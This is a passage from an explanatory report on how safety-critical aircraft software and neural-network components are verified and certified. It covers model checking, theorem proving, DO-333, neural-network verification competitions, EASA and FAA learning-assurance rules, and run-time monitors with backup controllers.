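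If the proof succeeds, the property holds in every behaviour that the model allows, as long as the assumptions are true. If the property is false, the tool can often produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it. The tool may also run out of time or memory before showing whether the property holds. A proof does not give a failure rate. When engineers add up the ways the avoidance function could fail, a proof can let them leave out mistakes in the program's logic, but they still have to count failures of the camera and the radio.

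### Model checking

Suppose that the aircraft's software has three modes. In Cruise it follows its route, in Avoid it manoeuvres away from traffic, and in Return it flies home because it has lost the radio link. Once a second it receives two facts, whether there is a conflict with other traffic and whether the link is up. A programmer writes these rules for the next mode:

- In Cruise, change to Return if the link is down. Otherwise, change to Avoid if there is a conflict.
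- In Avoid, change to Cruise when the conflict ends.
- In Return, change to Cruise when the link comes back.

The property is that the next mode is Avoid whenever there is a conflict. In model checking, which Patchett and colleagues describe as the most popular form of formal verification, a tool explores every possible execution and checks each one against the property. Three modes and four combinations of inputs make 12 cases, six of which involve a conflict.

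| Current mode | Link | Next mode | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Up | Avoid | Holds |
| Cruise | Down | Return | Fails |
| Avoid | Up | Avoid | Holds |
| Avoid | Down | Avoid | Holds |
| Return | Up | Cruise | Fails |
| Return | Down | Return | Fails |

Each rule looks sensible by itself, and a test of the avoidance function with a working radio would pass. The model checker returns the shortest route to a failure, in which the link drops just as a conflict begins. The programmer can correct the design by checking for a conflict first in every mode. All six cases then lead to Avoid, and the property holds for flights of any length. Ten seconds of flight allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, different sequences of inputs, but the tool does not need to try each one because they all pass through the same 12 cases.

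The number of cases grows quickly as the software stores more information. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion states, and ten more multiply that by about a thousand. Engineers keep the number down by simplifying the model, for example by replacing a distance in metres with "near" or "far". They then have to show that the simplification has not hidden a dangerous case.

### Theorem proving

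A tool cannot list every possible height, because height varies continuously. In theorem proving, an engineer derives the property from the rules by logical steps, and software checks each step.

Suppose the aircraft must stay at or above 150 metres during a manoeuvre. It starts at or above that height, it descends by at most 5 metres a second, and the program allows a descent only from 155 metres or more. If the aircraft is at 155 metres or more, a second's descent leaves it at 150 or higher. If it is below 155 metres, the program does not let it descend. Either way, it is still at or above 150 metres a second later, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that.

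This short argument covers infinitely many heights, but it assumes an accurate altimeter. If the altimeter can read 10 metres too high, the program may receive a reading of 160 metres when the true height is 150 and let the aircraft descend to 145. Raising the threshold from 155 to 165 metres makes the proof valid again, but a downdraught that pushes the aircraft down faster than 5 metres a second would invalidate it.

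Theorem proving can handle richer models than model checking, but it takes more skill because somebody usually has to find the fact that stays true from one step to the next. In this example, that fact was the requirement itself, which is rarely the case for a real program.

### What DO-333 allows

RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, alongside DO-178C in 2011. DO-333 lets a developer meet some of DO-178C's objectives by proof instead of review or testing. A developer who proves that the code respects the 150-metre limit for all inputs does not have to write test cases for that requirement. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380.

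Under the supplement, the developer must write the requirement in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and must state and justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. A proof about source code does not automatically apply to the machine code that the aircraft runs, so the developer must show that translation preserves the property or analyse the machine code itself.

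Structural coverage needs a substitute too, because a developer who proves a property may have no tests to measure. DO-333 therefore requires evidence that the requirements are complete, that the proofs cover each of them fully, and that the program contains no unneeded code or unintended data flows. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code cannot show that the code and the hardware work together.

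### Proving that decisions fit beliefs

The three-mode example takes the presence of a conflict as given, but in flight the software can detect one only through its sensors, which may be wrong. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, computer scientists who developed their method at the University of Liverpool, address this by treating the software's decisions separately from whether the information behind them is true.

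The method applies to a rational agent, a decision-making program that stores its reasons explicitly. Its beliefs are entries in memory about itself and its surroundings, its goals are the outcomes it should bring about, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A continuous control system, such as an autopilot, handles the details of flight. The agent receives an alert when the distance to another aircraft falls below a threshold, but it never receives the exact distance. This keeps the number of states small enough for a model checker.

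The tool, AJPF, runs the actual agent program instead of a simplified copy. Whenever an alert might arrive, AJPF explores what happens both if it does and if it does not, so the verifiers don't need to model the weather or other pilots. They try to prove that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, whatever information it receives.

In one case study, the team wrote an agent to fly an uncrewed aircraft and turned three rules from the British Rules of the Air into properties:

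- If the agent believes that something is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft is turning right.
- If the agent believes that it is making a navigational turn near an aerodrome, and has not been told otherwise, it does not believe that the aircraft is turning right.
- If the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi.

AJPF verified all three. Wording rules exactly can also expose conflicts between them. Taken literally, the rules require an aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome to turn both right and left. The second property avoids this conflict because it covers only turns made for navigation.

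A failed proof can be just as useful. The same group tried to prove that a satellite agent would always return to its path after a fuel leak pushed it off. The attempt uncovered a bug: if the satellite received an order to move elsewhere while it was correcting its path, it could try to reach two places at once.

There is a good argument for limiting a proof to what an agent decides given its beliefs. Regulators can examine every decision an agent might make, whereas they have to trust a pilot's good judgement. Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier may need to know why a machine did something. A car that speeds because it misread the limit has a different fault from one that speeds because it judged that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident.

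But a correct decision based on a false belief can still kill people. Suppose that the freight aircraft meets a conflict once in 1,000 hours and its sensors miss one conflict in 10,000. Even if it always decided correctly, it would fail to respond once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. In the Cruise collision, a proof that the car always pulled over when it believed it had been in a side impact would have succeeded without revealing that the car could move while a person's position was uncertain. Trying to prove that it never did so would have exposed this flaw, if somebody had thought to attempt it.

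The approach also requires a programmer to have written the agent's decisions as explicit plans. It doesn't extend to an agent that learns new plans or invents them in flight, unless those plans are also verified. The aircraft study covered only three of many rules. Patchett and colleagues, who include Fisher, claim only that such work has matched a pilot's decisions "at a basic level".

Larger systems need several kinds of proof. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) examines vehicles that follow one another closely in a convoy. The model checker AJPF could not check timing and needed too much computing power to check the whole convoy, so the study used AJPF for each vehicle's decisions and a second model checker, Uppaal, for the timing. It assumed that vehicles changed lanes safely. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and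 Time* (2018), Kamali, Linker and Fisher replaced part of that assumption with reasoning about the space each vehicle occupies. Their model describes regions of road without distances in metres, so other evidence must still show that a real car has enough room.

### A neural network small enough to check by hand

A neural network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the products and passes the results through simple functions. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network often repeats these steps many millions of times, and it contains no written plans to inspect.

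Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs would still leave others untested. A verifier instead calculates the range of each part. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does that of the second. Their sum is therefore at most 2, but this bound is too weak to prove the property.

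These interval bounds are loose because they allow both units to reach 1 together, which can never happen. Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is zero and the first is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit is zero and the second is at most 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds. If the property had required an output of at most 0.9, the inputs 1 and 0 would have been a counterexample.

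Each unit can be on or off, so each added unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Better bounds can avoid much of the splitting. For any number z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units by that straight line gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. Current tools compute such bounds for the whole network, split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, and discard each part once they have settled it.

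### From Reluplex to the current competition

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its very large lookup tables. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the intruder. The network scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

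In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving properties of these networks. One property was that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and first looks for a counterexample without requiring every ReLU's output to be correct. It then repairs the incorrect ReLUs one by one, and splits a ReLU into separate on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing. This made it possible to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, but queries took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

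Those queries are now routine. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and refuted 47. A refutation does not necessarily mean that the system gives dangerous advice, because some of the properties concern the scores of advisories it would not issue.

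The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also attempted much larger networks, most of them image classifiers. The network in the second row is a very small transformer, the design that underlies large language models.

| Network | Learned numbers | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
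| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries changed only one pixel, and the designers of the two middle sets had removed queries that a basic method could easily settle. The 2025 results may be out of date, because *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced another competition for July 2026.

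### When the prover is wrong

Verification tools are programs and have bugs. To test for these, one set of 50 queries in the 2025 competition contained a hidden counterexample in every query, so any claimed proof would be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the set. Two other tools claimed 12 and 18 proofs, and the competition's scoring gave them points for these false proofs. The tool that claimed 12 was one of the three that settled every ACAS Xu query.

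Rounding causes subtler problems. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. One tool, which uses statistical methods for some large networks, reported 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 set. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 counted as wrong, and the tool fell from first place on that set to last.

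Verification tools sometimes report proofs of false statements. An agency can ask for a second tool's answer, but it is better for each tool to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a developer would find it hard to meet DO-333's requirement for a sound method with these tools.

### Properties that nobody can write down

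The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "an intruder directly ahead" with a few inequalities. No such formula identifies the camera images that contain a glider. If engineers had one, they could find gliders with it and would not need the network.

Verifiers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image that the network labels correctly and prove that the label stays the same under every small change of a certain kind. For the vision transformer, each colour value could change by one level out of 255. Another set of queries in the competition let a camera move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A glider's image changes far more than that in one second. A proof of robustness around a thousand photographs also doesn't cover a glider in haze if none of the photographs shows haze.

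The best reply so far is to include a model of the camera in the proof. In one set of queries, a generative network produces runway images from an aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and a second network steers the aircraft from those images. People can then state the property to be proved in terms of position and heading, which they know how to define. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 queries, proving the property in 59 and disproving it in one.

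A similar set joins a network that generates images of a car at a given distance to one that estimates the distance. The best tools proved 9 of its queries and refuted 12, so the method does find errors. But it covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces haze, the proof doesn't cover haze, just as tests in a simulator without haze wouldn't. Engineers therefore have to validate the generator in much the same way as a simulator.

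### Proofs about the whole encounter

A network can satisfy every property about its individual outputs and still cause a collision between aircraft. It might command a climb a second too late, or switch repeatedly between commands. Closed-loop reachability addresses this by calculating every state the aircraft could reach as the network issues a command, the aircraft moves, and the network issues another command.

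Suppose the freight aircraft starts 40 to 50 metres above an intruder and its software makes it climb away at 2 to 4 metres a second. After one second the separation is between 42 and 54 metres, and after ten seconds it is between 60 and 90. If the requirement is 30 metres, the whole range is safe at every step, so the proof covers every starting height and climb rate within those limits.

In a real calculation, the climb rate depends on the network's output, which depends on the separation a moment earlier. At each step, the tools enclose the exact result in a slightly larger shape, and the excess carries into the next step. If each step enlarged the shape by 10 per cent, it would be about 45 times the correct size after 40 steps. It would then overlap the danger zone even if no real aircraft could get there.

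*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems. One is VerticalCAS, a version of the collision-avoidance system that issues climb and descent advisories. It uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with 100 hidden units. At the start, the aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet (40 metres) below it. The pilot responds to a new advisory every second, and the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

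| Initial rate of descent | Pilot always chooses the middle response | Pilot always chooses the response that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

Each answer took less than half a second. The boundary in this table is more useful to a certifier than a pass or a fail, because it gives the descent rate above which the function is not enough on its own. It also shows how much the result depends on the pilot. In the refuted cases, the aircraft after ten seconds are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so these are not near-collisions. The proofs also cover less than they appear to. A pilot with three possible responses at each of ten steps could respond in 59,049 ways, and always choosing the closest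 response is only one of them.

Closed-loop proofs therefore answer the objection about components, but only for small systems. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand units or five hidden layers, and none uses a camera. Spacecraft docking remains unsolved. Simulated dockings look stable, but the calculated range of positions grows too wide for the proof to succeed over the 40 seconds it must cover. One tool succeeded on an easier version with half the range of starting speeds. For a small quadrotor drone, one tool needed almost an hour to complete a proof covering five seconds of flight, while another took 33 seconds.

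The 2026 results were almost the same as those of 2025, except that one tool calculated faster. Changing how a controller is trained can help verification more than faster computing. One tool took 2 seconds to verify a robot controller trained to tolerate uncertain inputs and 412 seconds to verify one trained in the ordinary way.

### When the model is wrong

One of the 12 problems is to determine whether a controller can bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. The controller updates its output every twentieth of a second. Three tools modelled it that way and proved that it succeeds. The fourth can only model a controller that responds continuously, and it found a violation. Both results are correct for the models used, but only the first model matches the controller. The mismatch caused a false alarm here, but in another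 system it could just as easily produce a false assurance.

No model of the open sky will be exact. Engineers can allow for some of the error by including it in the proof, as the altimeter example did with its 10-metre error. One of the competition problems adds a small unknown disturbance to a car's acceleration, and the tools have to prove that the car still reaches its goal. This works for errors whose size engineers can bound, but not for things the model leaves out, such as a laser pointed at the camera. "Guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to extend proofs to general-purpose AI, has the same problem with a much larger model.

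To prove a property, developers must at least write down their assumptions. The developer of the freight aircraft can then test those assumptions in flight, checking whether the altimeter stays accurate to within 10 metres and whether the aircraft ever descends faster than 5 metres a second. This is a much smaller task than searching for every way the aircraft could break the 150-metre limit. The developer can also prove properties of a simple run-time monitor that reacts when an assumption fails.

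Patchett and colleagues suggest that developers first prove that the decision-making software meets its logical specification, then connect it to simple simulations that run quickly through many situations, and then to detailed simulations of cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Flight tests would concentrate on the doubtful areas that emerge. The researchers do not expect an agency to approve an uncrewed aircraft on evidence from models alone.

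## Evidence for components that learned their behaviour from data

The freight aircraft's developer would train a neural network to find gliders in camera images. Engineers collect images and label any aircraft in them. A training program runs the network on a batch of these images, measures the network's errors, and adjusts its learned numbers, or weights, to reduce the errors slightly. The program repeats this many thousands of times, and then the developer freezes the weights.

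Suppose this traffic detector at first only alerts the pilot on the ground, who decides whether to turn. Engineers class its failure as major and assign the detector Level C.

### Why traceability fails

Under DO-178C, a reviewer can ask which requirement any line of code serves. The detector's million weights cannot be traced to requirements one by one. A weight of 0.037, for example, affects the output for nearly every image, and nearly every training image helped to set it. Retraining from a different random start might set the same weight to −0.2 in a network that detects gliders equally well. Whether the detector meets a requirement, such as detecting a glider at 3 kilometres, depends on all the weights together.

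Structural coverage also fails. The program that runs the network is mostly loops that multiply and add, and any image exercises all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. A well-trained detector and a useless one would get the same score, because they run the same code and differ only in their weights.

Once its network is frozen, the detector gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but its behaviour comes from the training images instead of a document that a reviewer could read. EASA's substitute for traceability is learning assurance, the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. This work must show that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalises to data it has not seen. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021),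 EASA called generalisation the main challenge.

### From the design domain to the data

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from the system's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the aircraft. Learning assurance adds a second V, so the diagram becomes a W. The developer first works down from requirements to data and up through training and tests of the trained network. The developer then works down again to put the network on the aircraft's computer, and back up through tests of it there and in the complete system.

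The process starts with an operational design domain for the detector, which is more detailed than the aircraft's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives one for a collision-avoidance system. It starts from how people will use the system and the conditions in which it will operate, then divides the system into functions and works out what the learned component must handle.

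For the traffic detector, the derivation might begin with the 30-second rule. If the freight aircraft and a glider approach each other at 100 metres a second, they are 3 kilometres apart when the manoeuvre must begin, so the detector has to find the glider before then. In a camera with 100 pixels per degree, a glider with a 15-metre wingspan, seen head-on from 3 kilometres, is about 29 pixels wide and 2 pixels high. The data must therefore contain many images of gliders at that size. Requirements for other conditions are derived in the same way.

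| Condition | Declared range | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 to 5 km | Gliders from 86 down to 17 pixels wide |
| Type of traffic | Gliders, light aeroplanes, helicopters, airliners | Each type from every direction |
| Background | Sky, cloud, forest, fields, sea, snow | Each background with and without traffic |
| Light | Daylight, with the sun in any direction | Images into the sun as well as away from it |
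| Lens | Clean, wet or lightly soiled | Real droplets and dirt, or validated imitations |

A reviewer can trace the 30-second rule to a distance, an image size, a group of images, and the test results for that group, but not to a weight in the network. This link is weaker than the one DO-178C requires, because it shows that the developer addressed a requirement but not which part of the network meets it.

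Developers of driverless cars usually define operational design domains through scenarios, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). The paper proposes that aircraft developers instead define them through the parameters of the data, and classify the kinds of data the component could encounter in operation. This suits the detector because it receives images rather than a description of the encounter.

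### Whether the data are good enough

Data are complete if they cover the whole domain, and representative if conditions occur in them as often as in real operation. With four distance bands and three directions of the sun, the conditions in the table give 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 864 combinations. Counting the images for each combination will show which combinations have none, but it will not show that a background, such as wind turbines, was left off the list.

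The two properties can also conflict. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves a glider over snow, a representative set of 100,000 encounters contains only ten of them, probably too few for the network to learn from. The developer can add more, but the training data will then overrepresent such encounters.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for such problems. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from May 2024, describes experiments on transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu with neural networks. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data,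 and tested methods for measuring them. None of the methods isolated even a few of the factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. The consortium's basic explanation is that measuring completeness objectively requires knowing everything the component could encounter.

Simpler checks catch some serious mistakes. Consecutive images from a camera that records 30 a second are almost identical, so if the developer trains on the odd-numbered images and tests on the even-numbered ones, the detector can score well by memorising the flights. The developer should put each whole flight into either the training data or the test data. If people mislabel 2 per cent of the test images, the measured error rate can be off by up to two percentage points, however many images there are.

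### Estimating the error rate

Suppose that the developer tests the frozen detector on n new encounters and finds that it misses a fraction p̂ of them. Its true miss rate is p. If the encounters are independent and come from the same conditions as real operation, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measurement is wrong by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, the developer sets the right-hand side to 0.05. Solving for n gives

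n = ln 40 / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84/ε²

| Margin of error | Independent encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | About 18,400 |
| 0.1 points | About 1.84 million |
| 0.01 points | About 184 million |

Each tenfold gain in precision needs a hundred times as much data. The inequality is conservative because it holds for any miss rate, including 50 per cent. If a detector misses nothing in the test, the zero-failure rule needs much less data, and 300 encounters support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100.

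If the freight aircraft meets a conflict once in 1,000 hours, a detector that misses 1 conflict in 100 will miss one every 100,000 hours, which is the limit for a major failure. The table below applies the zero-failure rule to the stricter classes as well. The last column assumes that the developer arranges six encounters with other aircraft per flying hour.

| Severity class | Permitted misses | Encounters without a miss | Flying hours |
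|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 500,000 |

A developer could easily run the test in the first row and could run the second at great expense, though a single miss would lengthen either of these tests. No test programme could complete the third.

These figures are for encounters, not images, because a camera taking 30 images a second records 18,400 in about ten minutes, perhaps all of the same glider. Repeated looks also help less than they would if misses were random. A detector that misses a white glider over snow in one image will probably miss it in the next nine, whereas one that missed one image in ten at random would miss ten in a row only once in 10 billion tries. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* examines visual traffic detection with the network joined to conventional tracking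 software, and what matters to the pilot is the miss rate of the combined system.

The calculation also fails if the test conditions differ from real ones. Suppose that the detector misses 20 per cent of aircraft over snow and 0.5 per cent elsewhere. The developer tests it mostly in summer, and snow lies beneath 1 per cent of the encounters. The expected miss rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.7%

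In winter, when snow lies beneath 10 per cent of encounters, it rises to

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 20% ≈ 2.5%

A developer who tested the system in 18,400 encounters would have claimed a rate of 0.7 per cent, give or take one point, so the true winter rate lies well outside the stated margin. Reporting the results for snow separately would expose the problem, but only 184 of the encounters involve snow, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ten points for so few. The consortium asks a related question about how the errors of a 95 per cent accurate system are distributed.

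### Bounds based on the training data

In its guidance, EASA asks developers for quantifiable generalisation bounds. One kind uses the training results instead of a separate test. Training selects one network from an enormous number of candidates, and that network may suit the training images by chance, so the bound has to allow for this. For k candidates, the simplest bound replaces ln 40 in the formula above with ln(40k).

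A million 32-bit weights allow 2^32,000,000 candidate networks. A million independent training examples then give a margin of about 333 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. For a network with 13,000 weights, the size of those trained for ACAS Xu, 100 million examples give a margin of 3.8 points. Software can easily generate those examples from the lookup tables.

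Researchers have much tighter bounds than this one, but the MLEAP consortium found a similar pattern with the bounds it tried, which were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. Some published measures even predicted better generalisation for networks that generalised worse. For a camera network, then, the useful evidence on generalisation comes mainly from tests on separate data.

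Robustness has a similar limit. The consortium concluded that engineers can mostly verify it only around particular inputs, as in the proofs about slightly altered photographs, and recommended combining such proofs with statistical tests and field trials. That seems sensible, although Numalis sells software for the proofs and so had an interest in finding them useful.

### From the trained network to the aircraft

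Developers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on the much smaller computers on aircraft, which often means storing numbers less precisely. Suppose the detector reports traffic when its score reaches 0.500, and it gives a distant glider 0.501. If rounding on the aircraft's computer lowers the score to 0.498, the detector does not report the glider. One such case does not matter much, but rounding could make the detector miss most gliders near the limit of its range.

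EASA therefore asks the developer to document every conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. For the traffic detector, this means rerunning the test encounters on the aircraft's own computer and comparing the results. Engineers then test the detector with its camera, tracking software and pilot's display. If the developer later changes the processor, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and an analysis has to establish which evidence the developer must produce again.

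The developer also has to keep records that link the installed version to its data and training run. If the detector starts missing helicopters, an investigator can check whether a new version had fewer helicopters in its training data. EASA prefers evidence about the finished network to reliance on the training software. A developer who wants credit for the training software must qualify it.

### The draft European rules

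On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people, and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns without labels, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA first included reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, in its guidance with the draft concept paper of June 2026.

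The agency described the proposal's main requirements to Halldale. Developers would have to define the operational domain and ensure that the training, validation and test data represent it. (In machine learning, developers use "validation" data to compare candidate networks, which is not what certifiers mean by validation.) They would also have to keep the data sets independent of one another and be able to trace where the data came from. Once the system is in service, the operator would have to measure its performance and detect deviations.

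Two restrictions would limit what developers can build. The first caps how critical an AI system may be, in line with EASA's earlier decision to exclude learned components from Levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers cannot obtain a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. The freight aircraft's detector could therefore alert a pilot, but the aircraft could not rely on it alone to avoid traffic.

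The second restriction forbids learning in service. The developer can retrain the network on the ground with images from recent flights, but must introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. The drawback is that a detector that performs poorly over snow will keep doing so until the next approved version. But if the weights changed during flight, the 18,400 test encounters would be evidence about an earlier version of the network.

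### The unfinished industry standard

EASA's proposal sets out what developers must achieve, and the industry is writing a standard on how to achieve it. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, began work in 2019. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It treats the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, and DO-178C will still apply to the code that runs them.

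The first edition covers only Levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. Slides from that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. An annual report that EUROCAE (2026) issued in June 2026 still lists ED-324 among the standards under development, but the report covers 2025. Supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, according to the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

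EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support the European rules. The FAA objects that it concentrates on how developers build a network instead of on evaluating the network that goes on the aircraft.

### The American approach

The FAA has so far preferred individual projects to general rules. Its 2024 roadmap tells applicants to use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and the FAA will consider learned systems first. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

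When existing methods do not fit, the applicant and the FAA use an issue paper to agree on what evidence is needed. For its altitude adviser, Collins described the network and its design domain, the data and training, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper recording how that evidence could satisfy the rules. The FAA did not relax the requirements even though the network was only part of a larger program.

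In meetings with industry, the FAA has also said that applicants should specify and show how closely a trained model's outputs match the correct answers, how large its error will be in use, and how much statistical confidence they have in that estimate. They should also show how the model responds to small changes in its inputs, how it behaves inside and outside its design domain, and whether the data cover that domain. Most of these are properties of the network, but the last concerns the data, so the FAA also gives some attention to development.

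### What has been certified so far

By October 2026, neither agency appears to have announced the certification of an aircraft function that depends on a learned component for safety. The altitude adviser came close to certification, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, think it shows that learned components can be certified. But they describe an agreed method of compliance for a Level D function, not a certified product. The adviser's network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can use to compute a correct answer to compare with any output, whereas the traffic detector has no such algorithm.

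Certifying traffic detection has taken longer than its developers hoped. The Swiss company Daedalean applied for certification of a camera-based detector in December 2021, and by April 2022 both agencies had opened formal papers on it. Daedalean planned to obtain Level C approval in 2023 and upgrade to Level B in 2024 so that its technology could land an aircraft in an emergency. The detector does not appear to have been approved.

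EASA was already applying its guidance to certification projects in 2023, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's paper of September 2026 still describes applications that the industry is exploring and names none that has been approved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), released by the US transport department's repository in June 2026, concludes that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances, but the research behind it ended in 2024.

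Carmakers have gone further with different evidence. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved a Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system under Regulation 157. Systems of this kind use neural networks to interpret camera images, but the regulation requires tests of how the whole car behaves and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. It does not require the developer to account for the training data, as learning assurance does.

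### Whether good data practice shows good behaviour

The FAA's complaint about the draft standard is the old objection to process evidence. A developer can document every image, balance every background and still produce a detector that misses white gliders. The objection applies more strongly to a network because nobody can find a mistake by reading its weights, as a reviewer can sometimes do with source code. An engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that agencies should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

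ECA, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track how the systems reach their outputs. Taken literally, this would exclude any deep network that interprets images. EASA wants only enough explanation and evidence to reach an adequate level of confidence, and accepts that some uncertainty about the network's behaviour will remain.

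EASA's argument is stronger where tests can provide most of the evidence. The FAA cannot judge a network by its behaviour alone, because a test result means little unless the agency knows where the test data came from. A miss rate of 0.5 per cent is poor evidence if the training images came from the same flights as the test data, or if nobody recorded how many encounters took place over snow. Good records don't prove that the detector works, but the agency needs them to know what the test measured.

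This defence gets weaker as the consequences of failure become more severe. At Level C, the agency could ask for a few hundred new encounters, chosen by someone other than the developer, and the observed results would largely settle the matter. For a catastrophic failure condition it would need millions, so almost all its confidence would have to come from the quality of the data and the training. MLEAP found no method for directly measuring even the completeness of the data. Keeping learned components out of Levels A and B is therefore reasonable on present evidence, and better record-keeping alone would not justify lifting the limit.

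## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

An agency that won't rely on a neural network to prevent a catastrophe can still approve an aircraft that carries one if a simpler system can take over in time. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a verified monitor watches a component that nobody has fully verified and takes control away from it when necessary. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

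### The Simplex design

The best-known version, Simplex, got its name in a 1998 paper. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace its history and quote a later summary of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The design has four parts:

- A complex controller normally runs the vehicle and may contain a neural network.
- A simple, verified backup controller can keep the vehicle safe but does little else.
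- A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe.
- A switch passes on the commands of whichever controller the monitor selects.

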